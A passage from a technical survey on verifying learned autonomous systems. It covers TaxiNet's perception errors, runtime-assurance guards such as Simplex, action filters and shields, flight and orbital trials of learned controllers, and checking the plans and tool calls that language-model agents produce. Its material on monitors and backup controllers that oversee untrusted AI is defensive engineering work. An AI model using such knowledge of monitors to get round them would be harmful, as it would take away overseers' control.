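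One version of TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, so each picture consists of 216,000 numbers. No unit in the network represents the centreline the way an entry in the Remote Agent's lock table represented "camera on". A modeller trying to shrink the network would not know which units to discard, and the remaining units would compute a different function.

One can instead build the small model from the network's behaviour. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report includes a set of queries about a taxiing aircraft. A second network generates the camera picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene, so the combined network has only four inputs. The set includes simple linear formulas that approximate the combined network, and the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin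 of the formula. If it succeeds, the formula and its margin can replace the network in an analysis of the closed loop. In one respect this is better than the 1997 work, in which nobody proved that the small model of the executive covered the original.

### Distance from the centreline

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses two safety properties from an industrial partner, which require that the aircraft never be more than 8 metres from the centreline and that its heading never be more than 35 degrees off. Both properties are precise, but they describe the aircraft, and TaxiNet receives only pixels. Nobody can write down which combinations of 216,000 pixel values show a taxiway from 8 metres to the left of its centreline. The list would have to cover wet and dry surfaces, morning and evening light, and every tyre mark. The ACAS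 Xu collision-avoidance networks did not have this problem because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

TaxiNet outputs only an estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A proof that this estimate never exceeds 8 metres would not show that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centreline, because the network could output 2 metres while the aircraft was on the grass.

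It is also hard to specify what the network should do. Unlike a deadlock, a wrong estimate cannot be recognised without examples. TaxiNet should make every estimate close to the true distance, but the only way to specify the distance a picture shows is to label the picture. The specification then consists partly of the labelled pictures and does not cover any others.

A requirement on the network can instead be derived from the rest of the system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, left the camera and the network out of their model and allowed the network's estimates to take any value. Their procedure started from the states in which the aircraft had already violated the property and worked backwards, ruling out every sequence of estimates that could lead there. Suppose the aircraft is near the left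 edge of the taxiway and pointing left. If the network estimates that it is pointing right, the controller may steer straight on, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The procedure therefore rules out that estimate in that state.

The remaining assumption is the weakest one that guarantees the aircraft's safety, so any network that violates it can lead to a failure. Obtaining it requires no labeled images.

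The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they proposed checking the assumption with a monitor during operation. A monitor normally has no access to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft needs TaxiNet to estimate, so they also derived a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This version tracks where the aircraft could be, given the estimates so far and the model of how the aircraft moves. It is stricter because it must reject a sequence of estimates if any of those possible positions would be dangerous. Its guarantee also depends on the aircraft moving as the model predicts.

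In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) looked for the missing terms inside the network. They designed a specification language whose terms are concepts that people use to describe pictures. To give these terms a meaning, they mapped the internal values of an image classifier to those of a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures with captions. A specification might then require that any picture the classifier labels a truck shows wheels rather than ears, and a program can check this.

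The method lets a specification refer to concepts such as "wheels", but the vision-language model also learned those concepts from examples. If it is wrong about wheels, the check is wrong. The method also seems better suited to classifiers than to TaxiNet, since captions often mention a runway but rarely give the camera's distance from its centre.

### Error rates in place of the network

The closed-loop study avoided pixels altogether. Păsăreanu and her colleagues removed the camera and the network from the model and put a table of measured error rates in their place. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures, divided the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, and counted how often the network chose each range. These are the results for the heading:

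| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

With the table, the closed loop is a small transition system with a probability for each transition. PRISM, a model checker for such systems, can calculate the probability that the aircraft violates a property within a given number of steps.

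The first two steps are simple enough to work out by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead:

1. The network often reports that a straight aircraft is pointing left, and the controller then turns it to the right. Including the errors in distance, the chance of a right turn is about 27%.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. A second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The chance that the network's errors cause one is about 3.7%.
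3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1% that the aircraft fails in this way within two steps.

PRISM did the same for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The size of the table depends on the number of output ranges, not the number of units in the network, so the method would work just as well for a network a thousand times larger.

The system also had a guard, which used rules extracted from the network's last layers to identify patterns of activity associated with large errors. If a picture produces such a pattern, the system discards it and takes another, and after too many discards in a row it stops. About 82% of the pictures passed. For these, the network chose the right range of headings 76% of the time, compared with 70% for all pictures. The calculated risk of failure also fell with the guard in place.

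The error rates are estimates from a limited number of pictures, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the results. Calculating the intervals was much slower, and they could not go beyond four steps within two hours. More data would narrow the intervals, but the results would still depend on the researchers' stated assumptions that the pictures come from a distribution that never changes and that each picture is an independent sample from it.

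### Errors that come together

Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the network misreads two pictures in a row, and the network misreads 5% of all pictures. If the errors are independent, the risk for any two successive pictures is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If whatever makes the network misread one picture always makes it misread the next, the risk is 5%, twenty times as high, even though the table of error rates is the same.

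The cause of the errors determines which figure is closer to the truth. *The missing link* (2021), on the safety of perception in automated driving, treats errors due to rain or snow as independent of each other. But an error caused by a car's reflective surface continues from one measurement to the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likewise expects that a system that overestimates a distance in one frame will tend to do so in the next. It recommends assuming such dependence unless there are strong arguments against it.

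In the two-step calculation for TaxiNet, the risk was about 1% assuming the two wrong turns were independent. If the conditions that cause the second wrong turn always cause the first one too, the risk is 3.7%. The independence assumption matters even more for the guard. A picture fails its check about 18% of the time, and the published model allows ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail and the system has to stop is about three in a hundred million. If a shadow causes the first failure and stays in the later pictures, the chance could be close to 18%.

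How long perception errors last can matter more than how often they occur. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. The car avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose, but only up to a rate of about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, it could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

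Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dealt with one lasting cause, the light. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures but in only 54% of the dark ones. They then made a separate table of error rates for each and calculated the risk of an excessive deviation over 40 steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline and points straight ahead:

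| Light | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for every picture | 30.7% |

The last row gives the figure that a single table would use for all pictures. That figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and much too low for one in the dark.

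Watson and colleagues also found a way to cover changes of light that nobody can predict. They look for a set of starting conditions from which a stretch of 20 steps has a risk of at most ε, whether it is bright or dark, and which still holds at the end of the stretch if nothing has gone wrong. The risk over k stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

in any order of light and dark. For example, if ε is 1%, the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. The bound is cautious, and someone has to list the conditions that matter beforehand. Within each condition, the errors are still independent in the model, although a shadow can spoil many bright pictures in a row.

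*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) avoids probabilities. It replaces the network with a function that gives a set of possible estimates for each true position. The sets are chosen so that the controller stays safe whichever estimate it receives. If the real estimates always fall within these sets, the errors don't need to be independent, but whether they do again depends on the camera and the network.

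### Repairing what a counterexample reveals

A critical section a few instructions long repaired the missed wake-up that SPIN found in the Remote Agent's executive. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tried to repair TaxiNet in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They started a simulated aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline, in varied weather and at different times of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and then stay there. It succeeded in 55% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway altogether in 9%.

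Finding the causes went well. The researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run succeeded, so the network was responsible for all the failures. They then plotted the results against the conditions of each run:

- In the early morning there was too little light.
- About 1,450 metres along the runway, another runway crossed it and hid the markings.
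- On clear afternoons, the network did badly at some times and well at others. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture during those hours. When they switched shadows off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

This diagnosis is as specific as a missing critical section, but a network has no line of code about shadows that a programmer could correct. The researchers could only change the training pictures and train again:

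| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on more varied pictures | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same, with the conditions spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with many pictures of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The training in the last row improved the network near the intersection but made it worse than the previous two versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained the version that succeeded in 82% of runs. Adding pictures of the intersection to its original training pictures lowered its success rate to 73%, while adding general pictures instead raised it to 85%. Adding a critical section to the daemon did not carry a comparable risk of damaging unrelated parts of the executive.

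Repairs to symbolic agents could also have side effects, but the Remote Agent's change board could see which lines of code a correction would change. No one could have told from TaxiNet's new weights that it would perform worse elsewhere on the runway.

If a change can't be confined within the network, engineers can try to confine it to the network. This is one purpose of ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues built. An engineer divides the system into components and gives each a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. For the braking system, the contracts are roughly as follows:

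- **Perception.** The estimated distance to the car ahead is accurate to within a given error.
- **Control.** If the estimate is below a danger threshold, which depends on the speed, the controller brakes fully.
- **Brakes.** Full braking reduces the speed by a given amount.

Each contract can rest on a different type of evidence. The engineer can prove the control contract in Lean (a program that checks mathematical proofs), use separate measurements of brake performance, and test perception in simulation. The tool combines the contracts, calculates the probability that the overall guarantee holds and the confidence in that probability, and records which evidence supports which part. After retraining the network, the engineer has to repeat only the perception tests.

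The tool also let Vin and colleagues simulate only the conditions outside the sensors' guarantees, which gave a stronger overall guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. Each test follows a simulated run from beginning to end, so an error that persists from one picture to the next also persists in the test, as long as the simulator reproduces its cause. The resulting probability still applies only to the mixture of scenes the engineer has described. TaxiNet would also benefit less than the braking system, because it has no second sensor whose guarantee could replace some of the tests.

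### Scenes that nobody listed

An exhaustive search needs a list of what can happen. For the executive, that list followed from the code, because the scheduler can switch threads only between instructions. TaxiNet's failures did not depend on the order of events, and the scenes it could encounter cannot be listed from the network or its controller. Fremont and his colleagues at Berkeley did not know at first which pictures Boeing had used for training, so they could not guess where the gaps in the training data were.

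Methods based on measured error rates inherit this problem. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, observed that nobody had investigated how the existing models of perception perform when the scenes differ from those behind the model. They proposed measuring this in three steps:

1. For each true state, count how often the network gives each estimate, and record a range for the rate, such as 2% to 6%, instead of a single figure.
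2. Let a model checker assume the worst rates within these ranges and calculate the highest possible risk of failure.
3. Collect new data where the system will operate, and calculate how probable it is that the new rates lie within the old ranges.

The guarantee states a confidence level and a minimum share of safe runs, for example "with 90% confidence, at least 95% of runs are safe". If the new environment looks different, the confidence falls, so the guarantee does not become false unnoticed. In tests on a simulated hill-climbing car, the method reliably distinguished familiar scenes from altered ones.

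Peper and colleagues took the median confidence over all states as their overall confidence, because a few states with little data would otherwise have made it uselessly low. Almost half of the states could therefore match the old ranges badly without affecting the result. Their formal guarantee is for the most cautious version of the method, which is less practical. Someone must also collect the new data before the system goes into service, which is possible for a particular airport but not for an unexpected change.

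Statistical limits on the error of each estimate can replace the table of rates, but small errors add up as the aircraft or car moves. Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, identifies this accumulation as the main obstacle to combining such limits with a proof about the closed loop. The paper's method makes the limits depend on the state and merges similar branches of the search, which made the results less pessimistic in two case studies.

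### World models built to be checked

An image generator can specify the scenes explicitly, but usually in terms an engineer can't interpret. A typical generator varies its pictures according to a few random numbers. A proof may cover every value of those numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 without anyone knowing whether the corresponding scenes include rain.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained generators whose inputs are physical quantities. Some inputs describe the state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and others describe conditions such as the lighting. A proof can then cover every level of light within a stated range. Because the proof allows the light to take any value in that range at every step, it covers both persistent and intermittent errors without assuming that errors at different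 steps are independent.

They tested their verification procedure on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starts, up to 60 metres away and up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells:

| Image generator | Proved safe | Failure found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey pictures, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier generator, grey pictures, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
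| New generator, colour pictures, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all of the 1,825 unsettled cells in the last row were still unanalysed. The failures are weaker evidence against the network than their number suggests. With the model's constants, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking, so in many of the failed cases it could not have stopped in time whatever the network reported.

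The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and settling all the grey cells took over 1,000 hours on a powerful graphics processor. A more basic limit is that the proofs hold only for generated pictures. The new generators reproduced unfamiliar pictures more faithfully than the earlier ones did, but the unfamiliar pictures also came from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

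*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the agent learns such a model while it works. The paper argues that the usual order, training first and verifying afterwards, fails when the environment or the goals keep changing. Instead, the agent would learn a world model in a form that a model checker can process, along with an estimate of how far the model may differ from reality. The checker would run throughout training and could reject a change in behaviour.

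Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The checker should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. This approach would directly address unfamiliar scenes if the agent could estimate well enough how much it does not know. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume either that the data do not change or that the agent has already explored everywhere. The paper is a research agenda and reports no agent that does all of this.

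### Inherited problems and new ones

Symbolic agents did not fully meet the five conditions either:

| Condition | Where symbolic work already fell short | What is new with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Named parts | The modellers of 1997 simplified the executive informally | There are no meaningful parts to choose from |
| Terms that are variables | On the Mars Polar Lander, "touchdown" was probably a stored signal from the legs unfolding | The input contains only pixels |
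| Correctness without examples | Lindsey and Pecheur had trouble defining a wrong diagnosis | Labels define the right answer for each picture |
| Local repair | Every correction to the Remote Agent needed new tests | A repair for one place can do harm in another, and nobody can read this from the change |
| Faults of logic and timing | The planner failed when turns took longer than the testers had assumed | Ordinary scenes, such as a clear afternoon, can cause failures |

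Proofs about symbolic agents also had assumptions that nobody had written down or enforced. If Garret's account is right, the Remote Agent's deadlock occurred because a programmer bypassed the language that was supposed to prevent it.

The biggest inherited problem is unverified sensing. Webster and his colleagues assumed that their unmanned aircraft's sensors were accurate, and Fisher and his colleagues left the accuracy of an agent's beliefs to others. TaxiNet does the sensing that those proofs assumed was reliable. When Fremont and his colleagues gave the controller the true position and heading, it met its requirement in every run they repeated, so the hand-written part of the system presented no new difficulty. On this view, learned perception took over a part of the system that the old methods had never covered.

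That defence is only partly convincing, because a conventional sensor usually comes with a statement of when it works. The laser in the braking system is guaranteed to work in clear air, so an engineer knows not to rely on it in snow. Nobody had such a statement for TaxiNet. It took thousands of simulated runs to discover that the aircraft's own shadow could cause it to make errors, and there might be other causes at other airports.

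A proof also does not require learned perception to be paired with hand-written decisions. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, the controller was a network too, with layers of 400 and 300 units. It received only the estimated distance and the speed. The verifier could handle it along with the rest of the loop, and the difficulty in the analysis came from the camera.

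## Backup controllers and action filters for learned controllers

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can still let it act if a trusted controller can take over in time. This is called runtime assurance. It goes further than a safety kernel, which can refuse a dangerous command but cannot brake a car that is already heading for a wall.

### The Simplex architecture

One widely used form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has three parts:

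- **The untrusted controller** normally does the work. It may be a neural network or any other program that nobody has verified.
- **The backup controller** is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the system safe.
- **The decision module** checks at regular intervals whether the backup could still do this, and switches to it before it is too late.

Early uses included remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012).

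The decision module must check whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe, not just whether the system is breaking a safety rule now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore distinguish admissible states, which satisfy all the safety rules, from recoverable ones. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the system will remain in admissible states forever once the backup takes over.

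The guarantee follows by induction over the checks. Suppose the system is in a recoverable state at one check. If every state it could reach before the next check is also recoverable, the untrusted controller may stay in control and take any action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately and keeps the system in recoverable states. In both cases, the system is in a recoverable state at the next check.

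The argument depends on what the system can physically do between two checks, not on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands. It would therefore hold for a planner, a neural network or a program that issued random commands, much as Rushby's conditions for a kernel cover any software outside it. Engineers can retrain a network without verifying the guard again, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

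The backup and the decision module, however, must run correctly in every cycle, and a crash of the operating system they share with the network could disable both. *S3A* describes a version that moves them to a separate chip.

### Braking for a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at its top speed, v = 10 m/s. The backup controller can brake at a = 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the distance every Δt = 0.1 s. The car needs v²/(2a) = 10 m to stop, so its state is recoverable if the wall is at least 10 m away. But it can travel another v·Δt = 1 m before the next check. The backup must therefore take over when the wall is nearer than

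v²/(2a) + v·Δt = 10 + 1 = 11 m

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that covers how far the state can change in one time step.

Now suppose the untrusted controller never brakes. The table compares an accurate distance sensor with one that reads 2 m too long:

| True distance at the check | Accurate sensor | Sensor that reads 2 m too long |
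|---|---|---|
| 11.4 m | Reads 11.4 m, car drives on | Reads 13.4 m, car drives on |
| 10.4 m | Reads 10.4 m, backup brakes | Reads 12.4 m, car drives on |
| 9.4 m | Already braking | Reads 11.4 m, car drives on |
| 8.4 m | Already braking | Reads 10.4 m, backup brakes |

With the accurate sensor, the car stops 0.4 m from the wall. With the other sensor, the backup has only 8.4 m to stop the car, which hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8.4) = 4 m/s even though the decision module and the backup both behaved as their designers had verified.

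If engineers know that the error is never more than 2 m, they can raise the threshold to 13 m. The drawback is that when the sensor is accurate, the backup stops the car 2 to 3 m from the wall, even if the untrusted controller would have braked safely a moment later. A network that estimates distance from camera pictures may have no such limit on its error, because nobody can specify which pictures show which distance.

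### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex system hands over all control at once. An action filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

Suppose the same car is travelling at 8 m/s, 7.3 m from the wall, and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². After 0.1 s the car would be travelling at 8.2 m/s and would need 6.72 m to stop, with only 6.49 m left. The filter picks the acceleration closest to 2 m/s² that still leaves enough room to stop, which is about 0.6 m/s², so the car still speeds up, but more slowly.

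At the next check the car has no room to spare, so this filter has to brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that make the changes smoother. A filter can do this by limiting the car's speed earlier, as the car approaches the edge of the recoverable set.

The simplest filter clips each command to a fixed range. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. A neural network turned the satellite by changing the speeds of three spinning wheels. During training, it could change a wheel's speed by up to 336 revolutions per minute every second. For the first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, the operators limited this to 50. The network had never trained with that limit, but it brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds.

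The operators did not fly the network without limits, so the test did not measure how much the filter slowed the turns. As a rough estimate, a turn takes 2.6 times as long with 50/336 of the torque if the satellite accelerates for half of the turn and slows down for the other half. The researchers later trained the network further with the flight limits in the simulation, partly so that it would no longer command turns faster than the operators allowed.

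### Shields from temporal logic

A shield restricts a controller's choices according to a specification in temporal logic. Researchers have mainly used shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Trial and error is dangerous on a real machine, so a shield can be useful during training as well as afterwards.

Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge for each move and must never run out of charge away from its dock:

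[] (charge = 0 → at dock)

If the robot is three moves from the dock with four units of charge left, it can safely move one step closer, which leaves it two moves away with three units. Moving one step further away would leave it four moves from the dock with three units. The robot would not yet have violated the formula, because it would still have some charge, but a violation would be inevitable. The shield blocks that move and substitutes another.

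A program computes a shield by treating the specification as a game. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the environment controls some variables and the system controls the others. The program finds the states from which the system can still satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system in those states, which play the same role as the recoverable set in Simplex.

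*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested this on several learning tasks. The shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every task and learned better in most, possibly because the shield kept them from wasting time on disastrous actions. However, someone first had to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. If that model is too cautious, the shield could still block the actions that earn the most reward.

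### Fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft already carry a runtime assurance system in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

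In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and at about the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

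The figures include only avoided crashes, so they do not show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. An unnecessary manoeuvre could be dangerous, and Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when it has to. Pilots can also override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one series of tests before the system entered service, a team flew 141 hours and carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries. These tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but they do not prove that it works in every dive.

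Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) described tests in which software agents from four developers flew it. The agents later fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

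Safety pilots on board the aircraft could disengage the agents, and an automatic system of "safety trips" monitored over 200 limits, as The Air Current reported. Engineers left the trips unchanged in 2022 when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. One of the main attractions of runtime assurance is that the learned software can change quickly while the safety system stays the same.

The safety pilots never had to disengage the agents during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This does not show how often the automatic trips intervened. The Air Current describes the trips as proven in the late 1990s, probably meaning proven in flight rather than mathematically.

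In later tests of learned agents, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop. In November 2026, the Swedish company Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E fighter (Kolibowski, 2026, *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*).

### Learned controllers in orbit

Several groups tested learned controllers in orbit in 2025, each with a different safeguard. The first two used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the International Space Station.

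*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) used a neural network only to suggest a path. A conventional solver then adjusted the path until it satisfied explicit limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. Starting from the network's suggestion instead of the usual straight line reduced the rounds of adjustment by 60% when the robot had to rotate, and by 50% with obstacles like those in the training data. The solver processed every path, so a bad suggestion should mainly have slowed the solver down. The safety of the path still depended on the solver's model of the robot and its surroundings.

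On 27 May, in the APIARY experiment (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), a network controlled the robot's motion directly. The team had about seven minutes for eight manoeuvres. During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software automatically switched to Astrobee's normal controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot successfully.

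The guard intervened successfully once in eight manoeuvres. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but suspected that the robot had misjudged its position. If so, the intervention succeeded partly by luck, because the normal controller relies on the same position estimate and the error could have misled it too. The researchers left verifiable safety guarantees to future work. The test showed that learned control was possible, but the network was less accurate than the normal controller.

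On InnoCube, a monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside the clipping filter. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or exceeded another limit, the monitor would switch off the network and stop sending commands to the wheels. The satellite would then drift, which was safe because solar panels on every long side could charge its battery while it tumbled.

The Safety Cage did not intervene in any of the experiments. In one series, the network turned the satellite seven times and came within one degree of the target on every axis each time. The satellite's ordinary controller did so in three of seven attempts, but that controller was not designed for such accuracy, since the most demanding task of the original mission allowed an error of 17 degrees. The measurements came only from the satellite's own rotation sensors, with no independent reference.

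Djebko and colleagues chose the Safety Cage's limits after analyzing possible failures, and called for research on formal verification to complement it. Some of the readings the Safety Cage used were unreliable. Below about 350 revolutions per minute, a wheel's measured speed could suddenly jump by 185 revolutions per minute although its actual speed had not changed. This probably did little harm, because the lowest speed limit in the later flights was 700 revolutions per minute.

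### What aviation regulators accept

The aviation standard for runtime assurance is F3269. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it to aircraft in general in 2021. It describes how to surround a function that is too complex to certify in the usual way with a monitor and recovery functions that engineers can certify. It is an industry standard, not a regulation, so even if an aircraft follows it, the regulator still has to accept the evidence for that aircraft before it can fly.

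Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers in commercial aviation must show that an aircraft meets strict safety requirements under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. No practical number of test flights could show this for a neural network. With runtime assurance, engineers mainly have to verify the guard, which is simpler, and Hobbs and colleagues call this approach a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

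The trials described above are weak evidence of what a civil regulator would accept, because they involved military aircraft, a small satellite and a robot inside a space station. Djebko and colleagues took the idea of the Safety Cage from a 2024 machine learning handbook by ECSS, the European body for space standards. A handbook of this type gives European space engineers guidance but does not certify anything.

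### Models, sensors and fallbacks

The recoverable set is only as accurate as the model of the system's motion. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, so a backup that takes over at 11 m is too late even with a perfect sensor. Engineers can allow for the worst braking they expect, but this again makes the backup intervene earlier than necessary on a dry road.

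For a complicated machine, calculating the whole recoverable set may be impossible, or the calculated set may be much smaller than the true one. The decision module can instead simulate the backup controller from the current state and check that it reaches a state known to be safe. This is easier, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions in the model of the aircraft that the proof used.

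Sensing is harder to protect because the decision module may rely on the same faulty estimate as the network. Running several copies of a network helps little if they all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea from control to perception and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. The protection then depends on the second source being reliable when the first is not, as in the braking system of Vin and colleagues.

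The last requirement is a safe fallback. A car can stop and InnoCube could drift, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane's backup controller could fly in a circle clear of obstacles, and that a spacecraft near another could move into an orbit that avoids it. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the decision module has to switch while the aeroplane still has enough fuel to land.

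## Checking the plans, tool calls and code that language models produce

Runtime assurance works best when a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, describe the danger. But an agent built on a language model often acts only through text. It writes a plan, issues a command or calls a tool, which is a function in another program that might read a file or send an email.

Plans, commands, tool calls and programs are written in formal languages with defined meanings, so software can check them, much as the Remote Agent team's validator checked finished plans. Each check covers one output and gives no assurance about the next. Nobody can model check the language model itself, which is far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle and accepts almost any text as input.

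### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. Human planners normally study the terrain and place the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

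Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own work. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA had developed for earlier Mars rovers, so the engineers' existing tools could read them.

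The engineers ran the commands through the rover simulation they use every day and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says the purpose was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic describes checking the rover's projected positions and hazards along the route. The simulation may well have served both purposes.

The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one example Anthropic gives, they had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. Between waypoints, the rover's own navigation system, AutoNav, helps it steer around obstacles, but AutoNav has only the rover's point of view and cannot plan far ahead.

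The engineers relied on simulation and review, which did not prove the plans correct. A simulation cannot reveal a sand ripple that is missing from its terrain model, and people made the change at the corridor after looking at better pictures. Two successful drives are also too few to show much about how often Claude would plan a bad one. But the checks did not depend on who had planned the route, so the engineers could use a simulation they already had. They estimated that Claude would halve the time they spend on route planning.

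### Temporal logic for an agent's procedure

An agent's tool calls form a sequence of events, which a program can check against temporal logic. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give this example, here in the notation used earlier:

[] (search → <> cite)

It means that after every search, the agent must eventually cite something.

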